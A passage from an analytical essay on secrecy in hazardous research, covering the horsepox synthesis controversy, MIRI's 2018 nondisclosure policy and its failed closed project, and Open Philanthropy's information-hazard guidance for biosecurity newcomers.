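While they were preparing the article, people were arguing about a recent experiment. In 2016 a team led by David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, recreated the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not make people sick, but it is closely related to smallpox, and the experiment suggested that someone could recreate smallpox too. The company Tonix had paid for the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. KPBS (2018) reported that the CDC already had a natural sample of horsepox but would not let the team use it commercially.

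*How do we control dangerous biological research?* (Lentzos, 2018) traces how the horsepox experiment went ahead and was published. American rules did not require a review, because horsepox was not on the list of dangerous agents and the money was private. Evans described the work at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, and *Science* brought it to wide attention the following July. Two leading journals rejected the paper. *PLOS One* published it in January 2018, after its publisher's committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Whatever the reasons for the two rejections, they did not prevent publication, because a paper needs only one journal to accept it.

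In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the synthesis of horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined 100 scientists who each consider making the virus and would do so only if they sincerely thought it good for humanity. The virus remains unmade only if all 100 decline.

The example generously assumes that the people involved are impartial, but Tonix wanted a product. In March 2018, Koblentz argued in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* that the scientific basis for a horsepox vaccine was weak and the business case even weaker. If so, the experiment may have gone ahead as much because of a commercial incentive as an honest error of judgment, and asking scientists to be more modest about their estimates would not have stopped it.

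Lentzos accepted Lewis's argument and wanted to go further. She called for collective decisions and for a rule requiring scientists, funders and publishers to prove there is no danger. She argued that weighing risks against benefits requires more certainty than anyone has about new biotechnology. But hardly any research on pathogens could meet that standard, and much of the work that vaccine developers need would fail it. A collective decision by majority could correct the curse without requiring such proof.

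Others doubted how much the paper would help an attacker. In November 2017, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall had concluded in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* that making this kind of virus was technically difficult and would remain so after publication, which would limit misuse by some attackers. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), the biologist Kevin Esvelt attributed part of the danger to publicity, describing how press coverage had spelled out what the published methods meant. Such publicity is an attention hazard, and warnings from worried experts can add to it. Esvelt proposed that DNA synthesis companies screen orders better, which would help even when the information is already public.

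In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesized vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that no one seemed to notice. When an announcement like this gets little attention, the dangerous idea spreads less widely, but few outsiders ask whether the work was worth doing.

### The National Academies' case for openness

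The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, had long favored openness instead. In 1982 the Corson report, written by one of their panels, argued that scientific achievement would make the country more secure than secrecy would, and that achievement depends on openness. President Reagan adopted the idea as policy in 1985. Federally funded basic research has since been free of restrictions unless the government formally classifies it.

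The Academies' National Research Council later applied the same reasoning to biology. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Academy Views Biosecurity, Access to Information*, the council concluded that restricting information was unlikely to reduce the risk of misuse. Restrictions would make it harder for society to protect itself and "ultimately are likely to weaken national and human security." The council preferred that scientists govern themselves voluntarily.

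Evans and colleagues think this asks too much of scientists, who are rarely experts on security and may lack access to the classified information needed to judge a threat. If a laboratory found an easy way to make something as deadly as smallpox, it would be hard to argue that the benefits of publishing the method must outweigh the harm. They also oppose letting officials decide by a simple estimate of harms and benefits, because authoritarian governments routinely call speech dangerous to suppress it. They would add independent oversight and protections borrowed from the theory of free speech.

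The disagreement is narrower than it appears. The council described the effect of restrictions in general, while Lewis and colleagues were concerned with a few unusually dangerous results. They also agree that secrecy can leave defenders unprepared. Even the Corson panel accepted that some research falls into gray areas where limited restrictions short of classification are appropriate, and it suggested that the scientists involved could limit distribution voluntarily.

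Imperiale and Relman wanted to develop that middle course. They considered classification impractical for research that starts in open, international laboratories, and most American agencies that fund the life sciences do not support classified work. Scientists and editors had therefore improvised in each of the three cases that Lewis and colleagues later chose. The toxin H case gives some support to tiered access, in which vetted specialists see more than the public does. Because the CDC group had the bacteria, it was able to find that an existing antitoxin worked while the sequence was still secret. This supports the council's claim that defenders need access, but it does not show that everyone else needed the same access at the same time.

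## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's closed research programme

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because MIRI expected a specific benefit to safety. The policy covered nearly all of MIRI's future discoveries, whereas scientists in the biology cases decided whether to publish a particular result they already had.

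Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the policy in a strategy essay written with help from several colleagues. Computer scientists usually post their papers freely online, and MIRI's departure from this practice attracted some press attention. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Axios described MIRI as the first organization to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, the policy director of the AI developer OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because others would learn from its consequences.

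The policy applied mainly to research that MIRI had begun in 2017. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a program makes small adjustments to a huge set of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody designs the final set of numbers, so it is hard to tell what the system is aiming at. MIRI hoped to find a different foundation for AI that people could understand and direct from the beginning, and its researchers wrote software to test their ideas. Soares gave few technical details, though he mentioned that the researchers liked the programming language Haskell.

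Soares called the goal "deconfusion", the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He gave the example that in 1700 even the best mathematicians could not say coherently what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. A student can do so now because later mathematicians worked out the necessary concepts. He thought that people were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

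The essay did not name a reviewer or set a date for reconsidering withheld results. According to a footnote, participants in MIRI's closed retreats understood that ideas would stay private except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. If MIRI applied that standard to its results in general, any participant could have blocked a release, which would have biased the institute toward withholding results.

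### The reasons for the policy

Soares said he was describing his own thinking and not trying to give an argument that would persuade any rational person. Only some of his reasons concern hazards.

The main hazard was that MIRI's insights might speed up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes computers more trustworthy but no faster, and publishing a discovery of that kind would do no harm. Probability theory cannot recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered the methods that can. Soares found it plausible that a successful theory of alignment would resemble probability theory in this way. He also thought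 it very hard to know which ideas might follow from an insight five or ten years later, so he favored delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

This is an idea hazard, and removing details from a paper would not have addressed it. But the argument has no obvious limit. Soares wrote that many insights near alignment are "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", and nobody can prove that an abstract idea will never help an AI developer. He gave no example of a MIRI result that had already helped one, and he noted that practical researchers were not using logical induction, MIRI's best-known recent result, which describes how a reasoner might assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved.

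Soares also acknowledged that the danger was smaller if advanced AI was close, since developers would then probably build it with existing methods before they could use MIRI's ideas. He was unwilling to rely on this because MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left.

Soares also argued that a promise of privacy would reduce self-censorship, which would help researchers even if their fear of advancing capabilities was unfounded. He wrote that many MIRI researchers avoided having insights when they had not yet considered how those insights might advance capabilities, and they usually had not because checking took effort. A researcher who expected to publish was in effect looking only for ideas that were certain to be safe, and might miss many important ones. With privacy, the researcher could have the idea first, discuss it with colleagues, and assess the danger only if someone wanted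 to release it.

The evidence for this effect came from the researchers themselves, including Soares. They reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely at closed retreats and in closed rooms. These reports are credible accounts of how privacy felt, but Soares did not compare the results of private and open work. MIRI may also have caused some of the inhibition by teaching its researchers to regard their ideas as dangerous, since Soares mentioned that the institute tried to encourage a "conservative security mindset".

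The argument justifies more than temporary secrecy. If researchers expect a generous release policy, they may censor themselves again, so the promise of privacy has to be believable. When Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, a commenter named Davidmanheim replied that biosecurity researchers also avoid discussing some preventive work in public, in case it gives bad actors ideas. The commenter agreed that keeping what one thinks about separate from what one discusses has a real downside.

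The remaining reasons for secrecy would apply even to a harmless subject. Writing for outsiders takes time, and Soares believed that MIRI would make faster progress if it did not have to defend half-formed intuitions to a wide audience. He compared its work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed these into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for those. Soares often met people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood their purpose, and he concluded that these readers were not getting much from the papers. He also mentioned startup founders who find it easier to concentrate while their company is secret, although he did not consider focus a major reason on its own.

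These are good reasons not to write polished papers, but weaker reasons to keep rough notes private. Donald Hobson, another commenter on LessWrong, suggested that MIRI post scraps online once it understood an area well enough to be confident that they were safe, since dedicated readers would study them in any form. These reasons may also lapse when a project ends, because a researcher who was too busy or too easily distracted to explain the work may then have time to do so, whereas a hazard can last indefinitely.

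### The costs MIRI expected

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers. It would help outside researchers less, and would get fewer useful criticisms from them and from visitors. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain social relationships. MIRI planned to reduce the damage to recruiting, and Soares was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. He thought that MIRI would probably face the other drawbacks in full.

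These drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier for most of its research. By 2018 it had more money and saw persuading the wider field as less of its job. Soares predicted that, overall, secrecy would speed up MIRI's research significantly. He mentioned one early success, a solution to the original version of a problem about AI systems that build successors they can trust, and said a paper would appear soon, "Or, at least, eventually." About a year later, a supporter of MIRI noted that the paper had still not come out.

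Readers of Bensinger's post identified some of the people the policy would disadvantage. Hobson thought of students who were teaching themselves from MIRI's published papers and might join it in five years. A user called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited goals, understood the policy but expected to be frustrated if the work merely repeated something MIRI had already found. John_Maxwell pointed out that NASA has had three teams independently write the same software because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. He suggested that separate AI safety teams could similarly catch one another's errors if they compared their approaches.

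John_Maxwell also gave an example of the criticism MIRI could expect from outsiders. He argued that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. He could raise this objection because Soares had published the general ideas, but nobody outside MIRI could make an equivalent objection to the software.

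### Secrecy between colleagues

MIRI had become secretive before it announced the policy. Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, describes working as a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected organization that ran workshops.) Taylor writes that in 2017 many colleagues were working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because answering might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects.

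Taylor also says that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. They argued that a real conversation about it among rationalists, the community around LessWrong, would make AI come sooner. She later published similar work elsewhere and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. Withholding a forecast is a much broader use of secrecy than withholding a new algorithm. A forecast may draw attention to AI and encourage investment, but by 2017 AI was already well known and well funded, so one more blog post was unlikely to make much difference.

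Much of Taylor's essay concerns mental health, and readers disagreed about the causes of what she went through, but her description of the secrecy rules can be considered separately. Soares replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood on a few claims. His examples concerned a plan for using advanced AI and some of Yudkowsky's tweets. He neither confirmed nor disputed the rule against asking about projects, and he said he did not plan to discuss the matter at length.

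Other readers argued about whether such a rule was reasonable. One thought that secrecy inside MIRI made no sense, since its staff presumably understood the danger of advanced AI and could be trusted with one another's ideas. Another, who did not know how MIRI's system worked, said that such rules were ordinary for people with government security clearances, who may share classified information only with those who need it for their work. Sometimes they cannot discuss a project with others in their own small group, or even admit that it exists.

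Taylor answered that the rule protected very little, because it concealed who was working on a secret project, and nobody could deduce an AI breakthrough from that. Taylor said MIRI could have let researchers say "I'm working on something secret" and nothing more. Someone else suggested that researchers might have found it easier to say nothing than to keep track of what they were allowed to share, but Taylor replied that the rule was mandatory.

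Her alternative seems better, at least for a small institute whose staff all knew that secret projects existed. The comparison with clearances shows the rule was not bizarre, but secrecy between colleagues can be harmful even in a government program. In wartime Germany, similar rules apparently kept Walther Bothe from hearing about the error in his graphite measurement. MIRI relied on an executive to notice which researchers could help each other. That might work for projects with similar descriptions, but an executive is less likely to spot a useful connection between projects that look unrelated.

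Taylor (2021), in *Occupational Infohazards*, a follow-up published that December, raises a more fundamental difficulty, which is that employees could not judge whether the secrecy was necessary because the information they needed was also secret. Taylor recalls Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build human-level AI probably already existed, and encouraging her to work out how to assemble them herself, since it would be dangerous for him to explain. According to a later edit, Soares replied that he had not meant to call this likely and had not expected either of them to produce a working design. Taylor still thinks her interpretation was reasonable at the time. Whoever is right, the misunderstanding lasted for years, and an ordinary technical discussion might have cleared it up quickly.

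She adds that colleagues constantly encouraged her to consider how publishing something might do harm, but not how concealing it might. MIRI also kept secret some mathematics about extortion, a subject close to the one Yudkowsky had banned from LessWrong in 2010.

### Paying for work that nobody could see

Donors had the same difficulty with even less information. In 2019 Larks, who wrote an annual review of AI safety charities, found it hard to give to MIRI in good faith when it disclosed so little. An organization could publish nothing because its discoveries were dangerous, because it had failed to discover anything, or because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. Larks accepted that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent and sincere. But talented groups have spent years on pointless work in isolation, and a donor who gives to anyone claiming to do secret good will eventually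 attract people who abuse the arrangement. Larks also worried that MIRI would make the field look unproductive by hiding its best work.

A MIRI supporter teased Larks for complaining both that there might be no good research and that MIRI was hiding it. But the complaints are compatible, because a donor who cannot see the work has to worry about both.

In a more serious defense, the same supporter argued that few outsiders had checked MIRI's research even when it was public. Universities and companies mostly ignored it, and the few independent researchers who engaged with it tended to say that they did not see why it would succeed, which did not prove that it would fail. The supporter had never relied on outside experts and had endorsed donating to MIRI because its leaders had reasoned well about AI in the past, a reason that secrecy did not change. MIRI had also reportedly taken almost six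 months to decide whether to publish logical induction, so its new policy was consistent with its past behavior and did not look like an excuse for a lack of results.

A donor could reasonably keep giving on this basis, but would be relying on trust in people rather than evidence about their current work. Published results had mattered to other donors. Two participants in the discussion recalled that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had made a substantial grant after its reviewers liked the logical induction paper. One of them remembered that the funder had thought poorly of MIRI's earlier work. Even the supporter began to understand the point of the technical research only after MIRI published a clear explanation of part of it in 2018.

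People can sometimes demonstrate secret knowledge without revealing it. Taylor mentions the mathematicians of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries who won public contests with methods they kept secret. If MIRI's software had solved problems that no other software could, MIRI might have shown the answers and hidden the program. But Soares had already said that outsiders would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. Even its employees could describe the work only vaguely. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris said that his part of the closed research involved thinking about various kinds of math and some implementation.

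Donors depended heavily on MIRI's own progress reports. In December 2019 the institute said that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with its concrete results so far. Larks gave the remark little weight because some organizations are more boastful than others. The supporter found it reassuring, since an organization trying to mislead its donors would probably have given a more positive report. The supporter wrote that without such reports it would be hard to plan around MIRI, because one might suddenly learn that its leaders had considered the research doomed for years.

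The loss of funding that Soares had feared did not come, at least not soon. MIRI (2020) reported receiving $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, roughly two-thirds of the total, along with $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. Open Philanthropy's support helped MIRI go six years without a public fundraiser, so the institute did not have to convince many small donors that its hidden work was valuable. Because a few large funders could keep it running, their judgment mattered more.

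### The failure of the main project

In the same December 2020 report, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They also thought progress was too slow, given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

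Some staff left and others looked for ways to rescue the project. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. MIRI's spending peaked that year at about $7.7 million, partly because it moved employees out of Berkeley during the pandemic. It is unclear how much of that went to the failed project.

MIRI still published some of its research. The 2020 report listed Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for describing the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and work by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel on reasoning when none of the possibilities being considered is exactly right. Evan Hubinger had also published a comparison of eleven proposals for building safe AI. According to the report, however, MIRI's public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so outsiders could not use it to estimate the quality of the closed projects.

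Over the next two years MIRI looked for a better plan but found none that its leaders believed in. In early 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, because it no longer expected researchers to solve alignment in time. Policymakers and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected.

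This nearly reversed the reasoning of 2018, when Soares described MIRI's only aim as direct progress on research and left persuasion to others. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By then the institute had communications and governance teams and supported only a small amount of technical alignment research.

### Would critics have found the problem sooner?

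Soares had predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research, but two years later the main project had failed. Secrecy may have been responsible. The organization had given up much of its outside criticism, and a critic might have identified the flaw in 2018 and saved MIRI two years of work.

The best evidence for this comes from a later and smaller project. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes a year on a team that Soares loosely mentored from September 2022. The team was trying to understand how an ideally rational AI system would pursue its goals. It would examine a problem, find it intractable or irrelevant, and move on after a few days or months. Kwa thought the team found too few concrete problems to work on and badly lacked feedback.

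As Kwa understood the arrangement, members could share their own ideas at their discretion but needed Soares's approval to share his outside the group. This rule was hard to follow because the purpose of the project was to learn Soares's way of thinking, and if someone used one of his abstract ideas to reach a new conclusion, it was unclear whose idea it was. Before sharing anything, the team would have needed a long conversation about where each part had come from, which Kwa says strongly discouraged sharing. Soares also kept most of his specific ideas about AI from the team because he thought they were close to capabilities insights.

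Kwa eventually discussed the project with Shlegeris, who had worked on MIRI's closed research. Shlegeris pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main one was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for it to expect easy discoveries that everyone else had missed. Identifying this problem required no dangerous technical detail, so the team could have told a trusted reviewer its general approach in the first month.

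In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa tried to estimate the benefit of the secrecy. The fear was that Soares's way of thinking would spread through alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work. Kwa guessed a 15 percent chance that it was useful for capabilities research at all. If it was, he gave it a 15 percent chance of spreading even if the team was careful, and 50 percent if members talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives about 2 percent with care and 7.5 percent with open conversation, so talking freely would have added about 5 percentage points to the risk. Earlier, when he was more confident in the methods, he would have put the chance that they were useful for capabilities at 45 percent, which makes the added risk about 16 points.

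Kwa stressed that every number was very rough, and he found it hard to tell a 10 percent chance from a 1 percent chance on such questions. The calculation also leaves out how much OpenAI would have gained. Still, it shows why the team might reasonably have been cautious at first and more open once it got stuck, when its ideas looked less dangerous and outside advice became more valuable. Kwa suggested that a group could be public until it began to produce impressive results and then go private, which is nearly the opposite of MIRI's rule. One reader objected that this would not contain the information. Kwa conceded that it might not work for a general way of thinking, which could spread before anyone noticed it was useful.

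Soares corrected part of the account, saying that he had made the agreement with Vivek Hebbar, the team's leader, and that the other members were to follow Hebbar's judgment, not his, about what to keep private. He said he had tried to explain this to everyone but had perhaps not succeeded. If he is right, the team was following a stricter rule than the one it had been given. A participant in the discussion had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people. But a teammate who joined later disagreed with the generally negative tone of Kwa's story, and Kwa himself blamed the result partly on the team's inexperience and on difficulty communicating with Soares.

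The project that failed in 2020 predated Kwa's and had senior researchers, engineers and far more money. Its leaders stopped treating it as their main work after about three years, without waiting for an outsider to tell them to. They may not have listened to one anyway. Independent researchers had been skeptical of MIRI's public work for years, and MIRI had continued with it. MIRI remained pessimistic about most other people's alignment proposals even after its own project failed. In 2017, critics who preferred ordinary machine learning would probably have told MIRI to abandon the search for a new foundation, and MIRI would probably have replied that the critics did not understand the problem.

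The project was unlikely to succeed, with or without secrecy. Soares described the research as "blue sky" and expected most outsiders to see no practical use in it. Researchers often fail at problems of this kind even when they publish everything, so the failure alone is weak evidence about the effects of secrecy. Openness would most likely have led the project to end somewhat earlier or change direction usefully, rather than succeed.

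Openness would have helped more after the project ended. Soares could not tell whether it failed because of poor execution, a hard problem or a bad theory. The cause matters to anyone who wants to try again, because another team could do better if MIRI had executed a good theory badly, but would be wasting its time if the theory was wrong. If others had seen the work, they could have helped to settle the question. TurnTrout's worry about repeating hidden results applies equally to hidden mistakes.

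Soares said in 2018 that MIRI's ideas would matter less to AI developers if existing methods were already close to producing advanced AI. In its 2024 announcement, MIRI treated this as a real possibility. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained by gradient descent, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected and made it seem more plausible that developers needed few or no new ideas. This suggests that secrecy about an alternative to gradient descent prevented less harm than MIRI had feared, although the idea, if published, might still have helped someone in a way that nobody can now observe.

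### What MIRI has said since

MIRI does not appear to have published a technical account of the failed project. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the 2018 general description, the 2020 statement and occasional remarks by staff. Conjecture, by contrast, later published its internal secrecy policy, partly so that others could hold it to account.

The subject came up again when MIRI held a public fundraiser at the end of 2025, its first in six years, with a target of $6 million. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many donors discuss charities, one reader asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs and what they had cost. The reader suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still say what kind they were, how many hours staff had spent on them and whether they were still active. A rival AI developer would have learned almost nothing from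 these facts, but a donor could have used them to distinguish a large failed project from a small one.

A MIRI employee replied that readers were overestimating the role of hazards. The institute had adopted closed research because it feared speeding up AI, the employee said, but it chose not to publish exhaustive lists of outputs and budgets because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one in detail. The employee added that donors who wanted to pay for a specific, measurable product should give MIRI less money. Outsiders had found it hard to distinguish this preference for flexibility from caution about dangerous ideas.

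When pressed for examples of success and failure, the employee gave a personal opinion. MIRI's published mathematical work on agents and the book were clear successes. An ambitious research project, which the employee dated to 2020 and 2021, had involved many people and was based on a speculative idea that might have been amazing. It produced "(essentially) nothing", but the employee still considered it "absolutely the right bet". The employee did not say what the idea was, and the dates do not quite match those of the project that Soares had already declared a failure in December 2020.

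## Open Philanthropy and the norms of the biosecurity community

MIRI's secrecy rules applied to its own staff and their close collaborators. Open Philanthropy's caution about biology spread further, to students and researchers who had never signed a confidentiality agreement. Open Philanthropy funded much of the work they hoped to do, and its staff advised them on what to discuss. Most of these people belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement's biosecurity researchers focus on global biological catastrophes, such as a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people.

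### A funder's preferences

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, the host introduced Andrew Snyder-Beattie as head of an Open Philanthropy program that had given hundreds of millions of dollars to biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's recent *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* grants include $3.43 million for a pathogen-detection project at the nonprofit SecureBio, $4.6 million for a policy commission and $754,525 for a University of Pretoria study of germ-killing ultraviolet light. Someone entering the field could easily end up wanting Open Philanthropy's money or working for a group that already had it.

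Open Philanthropy sometimes stated its caution in calls for proposals. In *Request for Proposals*, Binder and Snyder-Beattie (2022) offered between $500,000 and $2 million for research on how likely a biological catastrophe is. They recommended against "threat assessment", meaning research into the various ways someone could cause such a catastrophe, because they thought its harms usually outweighed its benefits.

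They asked applicants to treat the biology as a "black box" instead. In one scenario, scientists accidentally publish the outline of an agent that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Making it would take ten biologists two years and $10 million. In another, one biologist could make it for $1 million. Applicants were to help estimate how often per year someone would make and release the agent, which they could do without knowing what it was, for example by counting the terrorist groups that had sought such weapons or the state laboratories that had leaked.

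This method avoids most information hazards. It estimates how people would behave if such an agent were possible, but provides little information about whether one is possible or how soon scientists might discover one by accident. Estimating the overall risk also requires that information, which is hard to get without thinking about biology.

### The guidance for newcomers

Chris Bakerlee, who worked on Snyder-Beattie's team, wrote more general advice with Tessa Alexanian, a biosecurity specialist who did not make grants there. A version was online by 2023. The May 2024 version, *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), was for an introductory course run by BlueDot Impact, which says it has trained over 10,000 people since 2022, including those who took its AI courses.

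Bakerlee and Alexanian stressed that the document was a work in progress and not official policy. But it told readers who were unsure about a hazard to contact Bakerlee, Snyder-Beattie or Alexanian. Two of the three worked for the field's major funder, so a student with an awkward question would often be asking an employee of a possible future funder.

The first recommendation is to avoid brainstorming new ways of causing harm with biology. Discussion groups should instead use well-known historical examples, such as smallpox, the 1918 influenza or the Soviet weapons program. If they need a worse scenario, they can imagine a respiratory virus that kills 99 percent of the people it infects and spreads as easily as measles, as long as nobody speculates about how it would work. A list of safe topics makes similar distinctions. For example, students may discuss the fact that some companies sell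 synthetic DNA without properly checking their customers' orders, but a list of those companies would be a hazard.

Students should also focus on defenses that work against many threats, such as better protective equipment or systems that detect unfamiliar pathogens. Bakerlee and Alexanian argue that these would usually be the best projects even for someone who knew every specific threat, partly because their own choices of what to work on rarely seemed to depend on the details of a speculative weapon.

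Anyone planning a significant step, such as publishing a blog post, should first consult other people, ideally senior ones. This guards against the unilateralist's curse, in which one person releases an idea that everyone else has chosen to keep secret. If 25 people independently judge a harmful release, and each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly approving it, at least one of them will release it about 99 percent of the time.

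If all 25 defer to the same adviser, the probability drops to 16 percent, the error rate of one person. This is a large improvement, but any bias in the adviser's judgment would affect every case. Consulting senior people therefore works best when there are several of them and they do not all take their views from one another.

### What the al-Qaeda letter shows

Bakerlee and Alexanian's first example of harm is an al-Qaeda letter that biosecurity researchers often cite. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent it on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, the head of the group's military committee. The journalist Alan Cullison later found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda "only became aware" of biological weapons when its enemies kept expressing concern that they were simple to produce. The two men started a weapons program the next month with a budget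 of a few thousand dollars.

René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, suggest that Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. But Pita and Gunaratna also mention evidence that al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction had other origins. Former CIA director George Tenet traced it to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and al-Qaeda had a committee on such weapons in the early 1990s. The letter is good evidence that public warnings made biological weapons more attractive to Zawahiri, but weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored them.

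The letter also fits the guidance imperfectly. Anthrax was an old weapon, one of the historical examples that Bakerlee and Alexanian consider fairly safe to discuss, and a rule against inventing new weapons would not have stopped Cohen. The claim that such weapons were easy to make is what caught Zawahiri's attention, and it turned out to be false for al-Qaeda. The first microbiologist the group recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain. The letter therefore supports a warning against exaggerating how easy an attack would be at least as well as a warning against new ideas.

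### What early disclosure costs

The guidance includes a numerical example, which Bakerlee and Alexanian call contrived. Suppose a new weapon design accounts for 5 percent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and others will discover it and discuss it widely in exactly ten years. The world would then be exposed to it for 20 years. If someone publicized it today, the exposure would last 30 years, 50 percent longer. If risk grows in proportion to exposure, the design's contribution would rise from 5 percent of the original total to 7.5 percent.

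Early disclosure could increase the risk of a catastrophe by 2.5 percent of the total risk, though Bakerlee and Alexanian mistakenly write 2.5 percentage points. If the probability of a catastrophe over 30 years is 10 percent, early disclosure would raise it to 10.25 percent, whereas an extra 2.5 percentage points would raise it to 12.5 percent. Even a quarter of a percentage point is a great deal of harm for a single disclosure to do.

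The example also leaves out defense, the main reason to disclose a threat. Suppose a defense halves the risk as soon as it exists. The table measures danger in years of full exposure, so a year with the defense in place counts as half a year.

| Assumption | Public today | Public in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defense is possible | 30 | 20 |
| Only disclosure today leads to a defense | 15 | 20 |
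| A defense follows disclosure at either date | 15 | 10 |
| A defense follows at either date, but attackers already know the design | 15 | 20 |

In the second row, early disclosure is better because the defense more than makes up for ten extra years of danger. If a defense cuts the risk by a fraction *d*, early disclosure is better only when 30(1 − *d*) is less than 20, so *d* must be more than one-third.

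The second row assumes that the world would do nothing when the design became public in year 10. If people would build the same defense then, early disclosure gives 30(1 − *d*) and waiting gives 20(1 − *d*), so early disclosure is worse unless the defense is perfect. A delay in building the defense does not change this, because the delay follows disclosure in both cases. Defenders' need to know is therefore not enough to justify publishing a threat. A person who wants to publish also needs a reason to think that waiting would leave the world worse defended later, or that attackers already have the idea.

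If attackers already know, secrecy gives no protection in the first ten years and only keeps defenders ignorant, so early disclosure is better if the defense works at all. In intermediate cases, secret attackers pose only a fraction of the danger that publicity would create. A defense that halves the risk then justifies early disclosure if that fraction is more than one-half. Outsiders usually have no way to estimate that fraction.

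Telling only the defenders can be better than either choice. Suppose the defense takes five years to build. If everyone learns of the design in year 10, the world has five years of full exposure and 15 of half exposure, for a total of 12.5. If defenders learn of it privately today, they will be ready in time and the total is 10. If the secret leaks immediately, the total is 17.5. On these numbers, private disclosure is worthwhile if the chance of such a leak is below one-third. Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that careful disclosure to people who could develop countermeasures is sometimes right, but they warn that vetting people is hard, citing among other examples Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow.

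All these results depend on how long others would take to find the idea. The guidance uses natural selection as an example of an obvious idea that took a long time to find, since Charles Darwin thought of it about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace. But several physicists thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a week of hearing about fission. Nobody has a good way to predict how quickly others would think of a new weapon.

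The example also concerns a design that becomes common knowledge, which a conversation between six students rarely causes. If one conversation in a thousand did, the expected increase would be 0.0025 percent of the total risk. Bakerlee and Alexanian agree that a single discussion is unlikely to do much harm. They want a general norm because they fear that well-meaning discussion groups could produce most of the new ideas for catastrophic weapons.

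They are frank about the norm's drawbacks. They reply "Agreed, it's awful" to the question of how anyone can meet these threats when people may not explore possibilities or share information openly. They acknowledge that caution makes it harder to coordinate and think inventively, and harder for new people to understand what is going on.

### Montazeri's critique

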